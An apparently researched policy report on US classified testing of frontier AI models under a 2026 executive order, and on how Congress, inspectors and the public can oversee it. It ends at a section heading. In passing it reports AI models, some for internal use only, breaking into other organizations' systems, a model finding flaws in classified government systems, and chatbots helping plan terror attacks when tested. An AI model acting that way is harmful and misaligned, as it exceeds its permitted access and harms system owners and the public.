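# Public and legislative accountability for classified evaluations of frontier AI models

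## What is tested in secret, and what exactly is withheld

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Governments test some of them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a chemical weapon, often before the developer releases the model. In the United States, secrecy law now covers part of this testing, so legislators, auditors and citizens who want to know whether the government tests well have to judge work they may not see. How far they can do this depends first on what the government withholds, which varies considerably from one part of the process to another.

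### What an evaluation involves

The simplest kind of evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that examiners put to every model. Scale AI built one, called DualChem, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's model-testing unit. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They were right roughly half the time, and the best scored about 67%. Evaluators want to know a model's "uplift", which is how much it helps a person beyond what that person already knows.

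To test a model's hacking ability, evaluators build a practice network and measure how far the model gets in attacking it. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 this way in July 2026. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and an average of 28.5 for the leading American models. The later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is probably wider than it looks.

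Grading some of these tests requires secret knowledge. An examiner who asks a model about the design of a nuclear weapon cannot grade the answer without knowing the real design, so the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear warheads, runs its own tests. Tests of hacking ability can raise the same problem, because an intelligence agency may know of software flaws that nobody has published.

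Other tests start from public knowledge but can produce something dangerous. Developers often give the government a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to answer. If that version writes a working attack, the test transcript will contain it.

### Two kinds of legal secrecy

Presidents set the rules for classifying most US government secrets by executive order, and can change them the same way. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, an official with the authority to classify information must first determine that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide an error or spare an agency embarrassment.

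Restricted Data, by contrast, is secret from the moment it exists, whoever wrote it, without any official having to decide that it is. Congress created the category in the Atomic Energy Act, and it covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to make energy. The information stays secret until the government removes it from the category by a procedure in the Act. Under the Act's wording, a model that worked out a true detail of weapon design from published physics would have created Restricted Data on a company's own server. A court might not read the Act so broadly, but anyone testing a model's nuclear knowledge has to plan for the possibility.

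The government also chooses not to publish a good deal of unclassified information, which no secrecy law covers. Someone who discloses a classified document may go to prison, and a reader needs a security clearance to see it. Officials could usually publish the unclassified material whenever they chose, subject to any promises the government has made to the companies.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

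President Biden separated classified from unclassified testing in a national security memorandum of October 2024. The AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, was to run voluntary, unclassified tests of models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cyber operations, was to run classified tests of cyber ability, and the energy department was to run classified tests of nuclear and radiological risk through the NNSA. The memorandum is now mainly of historical interest. President Trump rescinded Biden's broader 2023 AI order on his first day back in office, and his own order on testing does not mention the memorandum.

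Trump signed that order, number 14409, on 2 June 2026. Its text is public in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Three officials lead the work under section 3, which covers frontier models: the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the director of the NSA; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days and had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and the Secretary of Commerce through NIST. The Commerce Department therefore had only a consulting role, although its staff already tested frontier models under agreements with the developers.

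Subsection (a) of the order requires a "classified benchmarking process". It has to measure how good AI models are at advanced hacking and fix the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination and must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the defense department. The order does not list Commerce or the Treasury among those to be consulted.

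The order's wording leaves some doubt about what the NSA director determines. On a strict reading, the director sets only the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as also letting the director decide whether each model meets the threshold, which seems the more natural arrangement, since someone has to apply it. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not name the official who decides what is appropriate. Senator Ted Budd assumed in a June letter that the NSA director does, which goes further than the text.

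Subsection (b) turns to the developers. The agencies must design a voluntary framework through which a company can do the following:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under terms on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, in part to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

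The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to those partners, which may be well before the public gets it. Earlier drafts of the order set the period at 90 days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, welcomed the shorter period because companies could fit it around their other preparations. Sacks also wrote that the framework should apply only to models that are "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to every new version. The order does not set that limit or give criteria for choosing partners.

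Under subsection (c), none of this authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. Section 5 has the usual clause that the order creates no right anyone can enforce against the government in court. Section 3 doesn't require reporting to Congress or publication, and it gives developers no procedure for appealing a designation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, describes other gaps, since major developers might decline to take part or the review might be too short to find a problem.

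### The testing unit that stopped publishing

The government had been testing models for some time before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the Commerce unit in 2024, and the unit added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, for a total of five developers. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* cites a spokesperson as saying that the two older partnerships continued under updated memoranda.

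According to NIST's May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had "completed more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on models that were still unreleased. Some later reports misreport this as 40 published evaluations, but the public has never seen most of them. The agreements did not promise publication, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency about testing.

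A second detail has also been overstated. NIST wrote that the agreements "support testing in classified environments", but Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* states flatly that the testing will happen there. NIST's wording leaves open how many tests, if any, have taken place in classified facilities. The unit's own page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the name the unit took in autumn 2026, describes its task as leading "unclassified evaluations".

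Within a week or so of the order, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story of 9 June (also published in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). The story relies on unnamed sources, who said that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials behind the instruction and that the White House also had CAISI take down the May announcement. CAISI continued testing internally. Some officials resented the change, the sources said, because they thought the order had set up a new group to do CAISI's existing job. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda and work closely together.

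The halt in publishing was only partial. On 17 July CAISI released its findings on GLM-5.2, with a full 21-page report that includes appendices on method, and its Kimi K3 assessment followed later that month. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the unit had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Yet later that month the unit released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the administration's new term for AI). These exceptions concern Chinese models or general method, and none is an assessment of an unreleased American model,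 which is the kind of test the order is about.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to release it and that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A lawsuit has led to the release of some related records.

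### Five things that can be secret

People who complain about "secret AI testing" can mean quite different things. The table separates five of them, as matters stood in autumn 2026.

| What is secret | Position under the American scheme | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| The test method | No public account of the cyber benchmark; CAISI has published some of its own methods | Classified, under section 3(a) |
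| The threshold | No public figure or definition | Part of the classified process |
| The result | Agencies share it "as appropriate"; most CAISI results unpublished | Probably classified for the cyber benchmark; otherwise mostly withheld but unclassified |
| The fact that a model underwent a test | Public only if the developer or the government chooses | No general classification; nondisclosure terms may apply |
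| The rules of the process | Participating companies have them, the public does not | Apparently withheld but unclassified |

The last two rows need some defense. In section 3 of the order, the word "classified" applies only to the benchmarking process. The framework is a separate product with its own subsection, and officials went through it with industry staff in August. Parts of it could still be classified, but the order does not require that. On the fact of testing, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even say whether they took part. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that his company had submitted its Astra model for review, which he probably could not have done if participation were itself a national security secret.

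Evaluation results are the hardest material to categorize as classified, proprietary or merely unpublished. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. Its stated task is unclassified work, so the default assumption should be that most of the results are unclassified but unpublished. Some may contain classified annexes or company secrets that the agreements protect. Outsiders cannot tell how much falls into each category, which matters because the remedies differ.

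### The case for secrecy

The White House declined to comment to Axios on the unreleased framework and did not respond to CBS News. The arguments for secrecy, some of which are strong, therefore have to come from the order's terms and from people outside the administration.

Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on the familiar questions without having the general ability. Scale therefore withholds its test data. A similar argument applies to the threshold, because a developer that knew it exactly could tune a model to score just below it. A columnist argued in Semafor's *View* that the real use of the framework is to give the government a head start on what is coming, which could help it in both attack and defense, and that the government would want to keep such knowledge private anyway. Because the scheme is voluntary,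 companies may be unwilling to hand over an unreleased model unless they trust the government to protect it.

These arguments work well for test questions and transcripts, but less well for summary results. The Kimi K3 assessment published a score for a simulated network attack, with American models for comparison, and the GLM-5.2 report disclosed that the model's safeguards allow help with developing exploits. Neither disclosure required the agencies to publish an attack. However, anyone could soon download these models. It is harder to justify announcing that an unreleased model can break into a given kind of system while its developer is still working on the safeguards, although delaying the announcement would address most of that concern.

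The arguments for keeping the rules of the process secret are weak. Disclosing how a company applies, how long a review lasts and what qualifies a firm as a trusted partner would not help a hacker or spoil a test. The Semafor columnist, though fairly relaxed about the matter, conceded that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. He attributed the secrecy to the science being young and the government having little to hide yet. He may be right, but then the secrecy would also be hiding how little the process involves, which an overseer would want to know.

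### Three questions about accountability

Accountability for a secret test involves three questions: who learns the finding, who can check whether it is sound, and who can act on it. The answer to each can be different. A committee might hear that a model passed but have no way to tell whether the test was any good. An expert who could find the flaw in a test might have no right to see it.

On the first question, Order 14409 names developers and researchers as possible recipients, at the agencies' discretion, and nobody else outside the executive branch.

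On the second, the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside party equipped to catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already hold defense contracts, have secure facilities, and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. A second assessment would take up time in a review that lasts at most 30 days, but the proposal shows that a test can have a second examiner and stay classified. The Federation also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners, which would require no declassification.

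The third question is the most disputed, because the order gives the government no power to stop a release. Just Security has argued that the order could not lawfully have granted that power without a statute. But the government has other powers. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* infers from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Center is an advocacy body and a firm critic of the administration, but OpenAI's account supports at least part of its reading. Both episodes are good evidence of how much pressure the government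 can put on a developer, but they predate the framework, so they provide little evidence of how the government has used the classified test since August.

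## How findings reach Congress, and where they stop

Order 14409 does not require anyone to tell Congress what a test found. Findings about American models reach legislators through laws and practices that predate AI testing, and the route depends on which agency ran the test. If the NSA found that a model could break into a well-defended network, its officials would probably tell the House and Senate intelligence committees. If CAISI found the same thing, the commerce and science committees would be best placed to ask about it, and they do nearly all their work in public.

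### Who oversees the testers

Congress divides oversight largely by agency, so no single committee covers all the offices involved in testing. The table lists the main committees for each office but leaves out the appropriations subcommittees that set the offices' budgets.

| Office | Senate committees | House committees | Do they routinely handle classified material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Intelligence; Armed Services | Intelligence; Armed Services | Yes, all four |
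| CAISI, through NIST | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Science, Space, and Technology | No |
| NNSA | Armed Services; Energy and Natural Resources | Armed Services; Energy and Commerce | Armed Services yes, the energy committees less often |
| CISA | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security | Fairly often, beside much unclassified work |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (White House) | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Oversight and Government Reform; Homeland Security | The homeland security committees fairly often, Oversight less so |
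| The president's science adviser (White House) | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Science, Space, and Technology | No |

The last column is a judgment about each committee's usual business, but the Senate's staffing rules are consistent with it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), a senator may normally have two personal aides with security clearances. Senators on Armed Services, Foreign Relations, Homeland Security and two of the appropriations subcommittees may have a third. Members of the Commerce Committee get no extra aide. The committee's chair can still obtain clearances for its own staff, so the committee can do classified work, but it has less practice at it.

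This division makes it hard to compare tests. CAISI and the NSA might examine the same model and disagree about it. The committees that could most easily read the NSA's report do not oversee CAISI, and those that do would have to ask colleagues or the NSA itself for that report. The Treasury secretary, one of the three leads under the order, answers mainly to another group, the finance and banking committees.

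### The duty to keep the intelligence committees informed

Section 3091 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *General congressional oversight provisions*, requires the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned. The 1946 law that created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy used the same phrase. The president must also report illegal intelligence activities promptly. Agencies do not need the committees' approval to go ahead with an activity.

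It is unclear whether the duty covers a benchmark run on a commercial model. The section defines "intelligence activities" only as including covert actions and financial intelligence. In ordinary usage, intelligence work means collecting and analyzing information about foreign powers and other threats. Measuring how well an American company's product attacks a practice network does not obviously qualify. The NSA also protects sensitive government networks, and a lawyer for the agency could argue that the benchmark is part of that job.

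The contrary argument starts from the fact that the NSA, which does the work, is an intelligence agency, and the order gives its director the central decision. The benchmark may draw on software flaws that the agency knows about from its own spying. A model that does well on it could be useful to the NSA's hackers, as well as dangerous in other hands. Section 3092 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, extends the duty to the heads of agencies and covers activities carried out "for or on behalf of" any part of the government. The NSA therefore could not avoid the duty just by having a contractor run the test.

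In practice the second argument will probably prevail. The intelligence committees authorize the NSA's spending, and a director who refused to brief them over a definition would risk a lot for little gain. But this reasoning applies only if the NSA is involved. If CAISI ran an identical test alone, the test would be hard to call an intelligence activity, and the Commerce Department has no comparable duty to report on CAISI's work.

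Even where the duty applies, agencies can dispute how much detail they must give. Agency heads must inform the committees only so far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". Under Section 3091, however, nothing in the law lets an agency withhold information on the ground that giving it to the committees would itself be an unauthorized disclosure. Together, these provisions seem to give an agency some control over how it briefs the committees, but no general right to keep them uninformed. An agency could plausibly comply by reporting that a model had crossed the threshold without explaining how it tested the model, which would leave the committee unable to judge the result.

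Congress might have a firmer right to hear about the benchmark if the NSA put it in a controlled access program, even though these intelligence programs have extra limits on who may know about them. More specific reporting rules apply to them. The Director of National Intelligence must brief the relevant committees and congressional leaders on each program at least twice a year. The agency must also notify them before it creates one, and may not spend national intelligence funds on it until it has done so.

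### Reading a secret finding

If the NSA briefs the committees in full, members will normally hear the briefing in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room the government has certified for discussing and storing its most closely held secrets. Legislators don't need security clearances because their office entitles them to access, but House members must swear not to disclose classified information except as the House permits. Senators don't take such an oath, though Senate staff with clearances must sign nondisclosure agreements.

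Few legislators could judge a cyber benchmark unaided, so the limits on staff access matter a good deal. NSA material often counts as Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category that protects intelligence sources and methods, and nobody on a representative's personal staff may have access to it. A representative from outside the relevant committees would therefore have to read an NSA test report without help from their own office. In the Senate, nobody may discuss information above the Secret level in a senator's personal office. A legislator in either chamber who doubts the test cannot describe it to a university computer scientist for a second opinion.

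Sharing findings with other legislators is also difficult. The chair of the House Intelligence Committee, in consultation with its senior minority member, decides whether a representative who is not on the committee may see its classified material. The committee can let the representative read everything, allow part of it, offer only a briefing, or refuse. It also decides whether the representative may take notes or bring a cleared aide, and the executive branch can ask it to limit access. The House Armed Services Committee is more open, and its rules let any representative who needs the material for their work ask to read it. The Senate Intelligence Committee keeps a written record of what it passes on and to whom.

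The executive can sometimes tell even fewer people. The law lets the president limit notice of some covert operations to the "Gang of Eight", which consists of the party leaders of both chambers and the two senior members of each intelligence committee. A model test is not a covert operation, but for other very sensitive intelligence, agencies by custom sometimes brief only the "Four Corners", the two senior members of each committee. If the NSA treated a finding this way, four of the 535 members of Congress would know of it.

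The law requires each intelligence committee to promptly alert its own chamber, or the appropriate committee in that chamber, to any intelligence matter that needs its attention. This is probably the most useful provision for AI testing, because it could bring an NSA finding to the committee that oversees CAISI. But the intelligence committee decides what needs attention, and the receiving committee must also keep the information secret.

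### Voting to disclose

The intelligence committees can also try to publish a secret against the president's wishes. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes the two procedures. In the Senate, section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, the 1976 resolution that created the committee, works as follows:

1. The committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest.
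2. It consults the majority and minority leaders and then notifies the president.
3. The president has five days to object in writing and explain why national security outweighs the public interest.
4. If the president objects, the full Senate considers the question in closed session. It can approve the disclosure, reject it, or send the matter back to the committee for a final decision.

The House has a similar procedure in clause 11(g) of Rule X. After an objection, the committee can vote to refer the matter to the full House with a recommendation. If the House does not approve the recommendation, the committee reviews the matter again.

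Congress has rarely used these powers. Point of Order (2014), a blog on congressional procedure, found that the full Senate had apparently never voted under section 8, and suggested that the elaborate steps might be partly why. When the Senate committee voted in 2014 to make public its findings on the CIA's treatment of prisoners, it relied on the executive to declassify them. Roll Call's *Intelligence Committee Votes to Declassify CIA Report* (2014) quoted Senator Mark Udall calling on the president to oversee that process. During a 2018 dispute over a memo on the Russia investigation, the Federation of American Scientists noted that nobody had successfully used the House rule before. It also pointed out that such a vote authorizes the committee to publish information but does not declassify it, which only the executive can do. In the end, President Trump declassified the memo.

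A committee could in principle vote to disclose how many models had crossed an AI benchmark's threshold, or that the NSA had tested a model for only two days. Such a vote would be a drastic step for so little information, and a committee would probably threaten one to get the agency to release the information.

None of this applies to unclassified information that the government withholds. In November 2026 the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, released Commerce Department licensing records showing that the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A committee that obtained CAISI's unclassified evaluations could release them in a similar way, though it would have to be careful with the developers' trade secrets. Since most of those evaluations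 remain unpublished, this looks like a better use of a committee's time than a fight over section 8.

### Briefings and letters in 2026

The best-documented classified briefings of 2026 came from the developers. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that in April the two companies separately briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff on their new models' hacking abilities and what these meant for critical infrastructure. At the time, Anthropic was holding back its Mythos Preview model from public release, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff.

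The briefings gave the committee useful early warning but no independent finding, because each company was describing its own product. A committee aide called them "proactive engagement", and the committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, said such meetings helped ensure that Congress was asking the right questions. Some members had also attended a separate demonstration of models with their safeguards bypassed. Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that Congress was "light years behind".

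Over the summer, legislators turned to public letters. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about the reported halt to CAISI's publications (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He requested that CAISI be allowed to continue its work alongside the NSA and to publish "to the extent possible", but he set no deadline and asked no questions. He argued that published evaluations help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

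Five Democrats, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote a more demanding letter on 3 August. As published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), it contains nine requests for information and gives the administration 30 days to answer in unclassified form, with a classified annex if necessary. The senators wanted to know:

- what standards officials use to decide that a model is a security risk, and which officials decide;
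- whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking;
- how a company can rebut a finding or appeal;
- what legal authority officials have when they tell a developer to change a model, and how they record such instructions.

The senators addressed the letter to the secretaries of state, treasury and commerce and to three White House officials, but not to the NSA director, who runs the classified part of the process. Axios reported that White House staff met with industry representatives the day after the date on the letter to go through the finished framework, while senators were still asking for the rules.

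*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, identifies him as vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, was asking in public who did what, but he may have known some of the answers from secret briefings that he could not repeat. His questions therefore don't show that the committee had heard nothing. Requesting an unclassified reply is one way for an informed legislator to make a fact public.

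On 5 August Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a different gap, the oversight of unreleased models (Office of Senator Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). The letter followed incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models, some of them for internal use only, broke into other organizations' systems. Banks asked how oversight could reach models that a company never releases, how well companies protect them from theft, and what information about them the government most needs. He requested a staff briefing within 60 days. The order's review is voluntary and leads up to a release, so the government may have no findings, secret or otherwise, about a model that stays inside a company.

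Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), he asked why CAISI's reports had been blocked, why documents about its testing agreements had been removed, and why the White House had ousted two of CAISI's leaders, one after four days in the job. He also asked whether CAISI would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda, since it had reportedly stopped publishing such results. He set a deadline of 1 September.

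None of the four letters requested the result of a particular classified test. If the letters received replies, those replies did not publicly settle the main questions. In late August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director had not said which companies were taking part in the testing. The framework was still unpublished in October, and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report three weeks after Budd wrote, but the timing is weak evidence that his letter had any effect.

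The officials had little legal reason to hurry, because a letter from an individual legislator does not compel a response. A subpoena can, but committees issue subpoenas through their chairs or by majority vote, and in 2026 Democrats controlled neither chamber. Republicans had more leverage with the administration, and some used it. In September, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reported that Senator Todd Young had warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electric grids.

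### Senator Warner's remark about Mythos

One secret finding reached the public through Congress, in a form outsiders could not check. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He cited General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, as his source.

Later that month, an official speaking anonymously gave the AP a narrower account. The official said Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies to test Mythos on highly sensitive government systems, as part of a company project to find and fix flaws in important software. The model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

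Finding a vulnerability means spotting a weakness that might let an attacker in. Exploiting it means getting in, which can require combining several weaknesses and getting around other defenses. A model that finds vulnerabilities quickly is very useful to defenders, who can fix them. If it can also break into almost every classified system with little help, the government has an emergency. "Almost all" systems and "certain vulnerabilities" also give very different impressions of scale.

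Still, the two accounts may describe the same exercise. The official said only that finding flaws within hours did not imply exploiting them within hours, not that Mythos failed to break in. Warner may have compressed what Rudd told him, or Rudd may have put it loosely. Warner may also have been right, and the official may have been playing the matter down. The official's account is more specific and more plausible, but the public does not know the official's name or motives.

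To choose between them, an outsider would need to know how many systems the testers included and what access Mythos started with. Breaking in from the public internet is much harder than finding flaws in source code the owner has provided. It would also help to know how much human experts contributed and whether anyone confirmed the flaws. Officials could probably disclose most of this without revealing the flaws.

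Warner faced little legal risk in speaking, because the Constitution protects what legislators say in congressional proceedings from prosecution. The same protection let him make one alarming claim public without the report behind it. The Commerce Department restricted exports of Mythos the next day. According to the August letter from Warner and his colleagues, the department's stated concern was a narrow jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, though the timing made it easy to connect the restriction to Warner's statement. If Warner's attribution is right, the head of the NSA was telling at least one senior legislator about a model's performance before the framework existed. The public cannot tell whether Warner had the test report or a few sentences in a briefing.

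### Inspections and complaints

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, distinguishes two ways a legislature can supervise agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, looking for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups notice problems and complain, and then respond to the complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms. Patrols take time and mostly find nothing wrong, while with fire alarms other people do much of the work, and the legislator who responds gets credit from those who complained.

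The 2026 letters fit the fire alarm pattern closely. Budd was responding to a news story, the five Democrats to the June restrictions and the OpenAI break-in, Banks to the break-ins at both companies, and Khanna largely to press reports. Members of both parties reacted within weeks, which is a strength of fire alarm oversight.

Oversight that relies on complaints works badly when nobody outside can see the problem. Secrecy leaves few people who might complain, especially when a test is too easy. If the NSA wrongly judges a model dangerous, the developer will know and has good reason to object, at least in private. If the NSA wrongly judges a model safe, the developer has no reason to complain and may not know that the test was poor. The public learns of the mistake only if someone uses the model to do harm. If Congress relies on complaints alone, it will tend to hear that tests are too strict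 or too slow, and seldom that they are too easy.

Only inspection can reliably find the second kind of mistake. The intelligence committees are equipped for inspection, with cleared staff, secure rooms and a yearly bill authorizing the agencies' work. It is unknown whether they have inspected the AI benchmark. Legis1's *Senate Hearing Roundup* (2026) describes a closed session of the Senate Intelligence Committee on 14 April that produced no public transcript, witness list or summary. The session may or may not have covered AI models.

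Inspection is also slow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tested whether four popular chatbots would help plan terrorist attacks, at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that all four produced plans within 12 hours of testing. The GAO began work in December 2025, ran its tests in spring 2026, and published in November. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) adds that the GAO withheld its prompts and the methods it used to get around safeguards. Hassan plans a hearing on AI risks early in 2027. The exercise showed that Congress can commission a sensitive test and still have the conclusions published, but it examined the companies' products, not the government's own testing. An inspector working at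 the GAO's pace could not correct a 30-day review while it was under way, but could still check a sample of past reviews, which might be enough to reveal a bad method.

### Bills that would require reports

The most direct proposal for regular reports to Congress predates the order. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would have the Department of Energy run "standardized and classified testing" of advanced models. Republican Josh Hawley introduced it with Democrat Richard Blumenthal in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and that only Congress could approve a change to that definition. Developers would have to take part before deploying a model or be fined at least $1 million a day.

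Under the bill, a developer would get a formal report on the risks found in its own model. Within 360 days of enactment, Congress would get a recommendation for permanent oversight, which would include a summary and analysis of test results and be updated at least once a year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

An annual analysis would improve on the order by letting a committee follow trends and ask, for example, why no model had ever failed. But the bill does not require a report to Congress on each model, prompt notice of an alarming result, or an unclassified version. It also doesn't say which committees should receive the reports. The provision for independent assessors is more promising because someone other than the energy department would check the work, though only "to the extent feasible" and in secret. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce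 Committee, whose members get no extra cleared aide.

It would be simpler to use the yearly intelligence authorization bill, where one sentence could settle whether the duty to inform the committees covers the benchmark. The Senate committee reported its version, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 20 May, 13 days before Trump signed the order. The House committee passed its own on 20 July. *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that the meeting was closed, as is usual.

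The House Intelligence Committee's summary (2026) lists a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, more money for their use of frontier models, and a provision to write the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center into law and expand its role. Another provision would bar the agencies from hiding financial information from the intelligence committees. This would strengthen oversight generally, since a committee that cannot trust an agency's accounts will struggle to find out what the agency is testing. The summary does not mention a duty to report model evaluations to Congress.

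The defense authorization bill, which Congress passes nearly every year and which often includes intelligence legislation, was also unfinished. By mid-October the full House had passed a version, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In November, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (The Legal 500, 2026) called the bill's future uncertain because the parties disagreed about total defense spending and Iran. As of 1 December, negotiators had not produced a final text, and the most prominent AI proposals for it concerned chip exports.

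The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on developers' own safety practices, was also still pending. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after the OpenAI break-in. By November, according to Lau and colleagues, the bill's Democratic co-author was rewriting it to expand incident reporting and require some audits. The incident reports would create new fire alarms, although mainly about companies.

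Any of these bills that has not become law by early January will lapse when the new Congress begins, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, including the committee chairs and subpoena power, but they have not agreed on who should oversee AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has declined to rule out a special House panel, while some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Senator Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the Senate Democratic leadership race to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. A joint committee with its own cleared technical staff could read the NSA's findings alongside CAISI's, which no existing committee is well placed to do.

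## Inspectors general, government auditors and whistleblowers

Congress rarely has the time or staff to inspect an agency itself, so it has put permanent inspectors inside the agencies. An inspector general audits a department or agency, reports to both its head and Congress, and can act without an outside complaint. These officials are probably better placed than anyone to check a classified AI test, if they choose to look and nobody stops them.

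### How an audit starts and where the report goes

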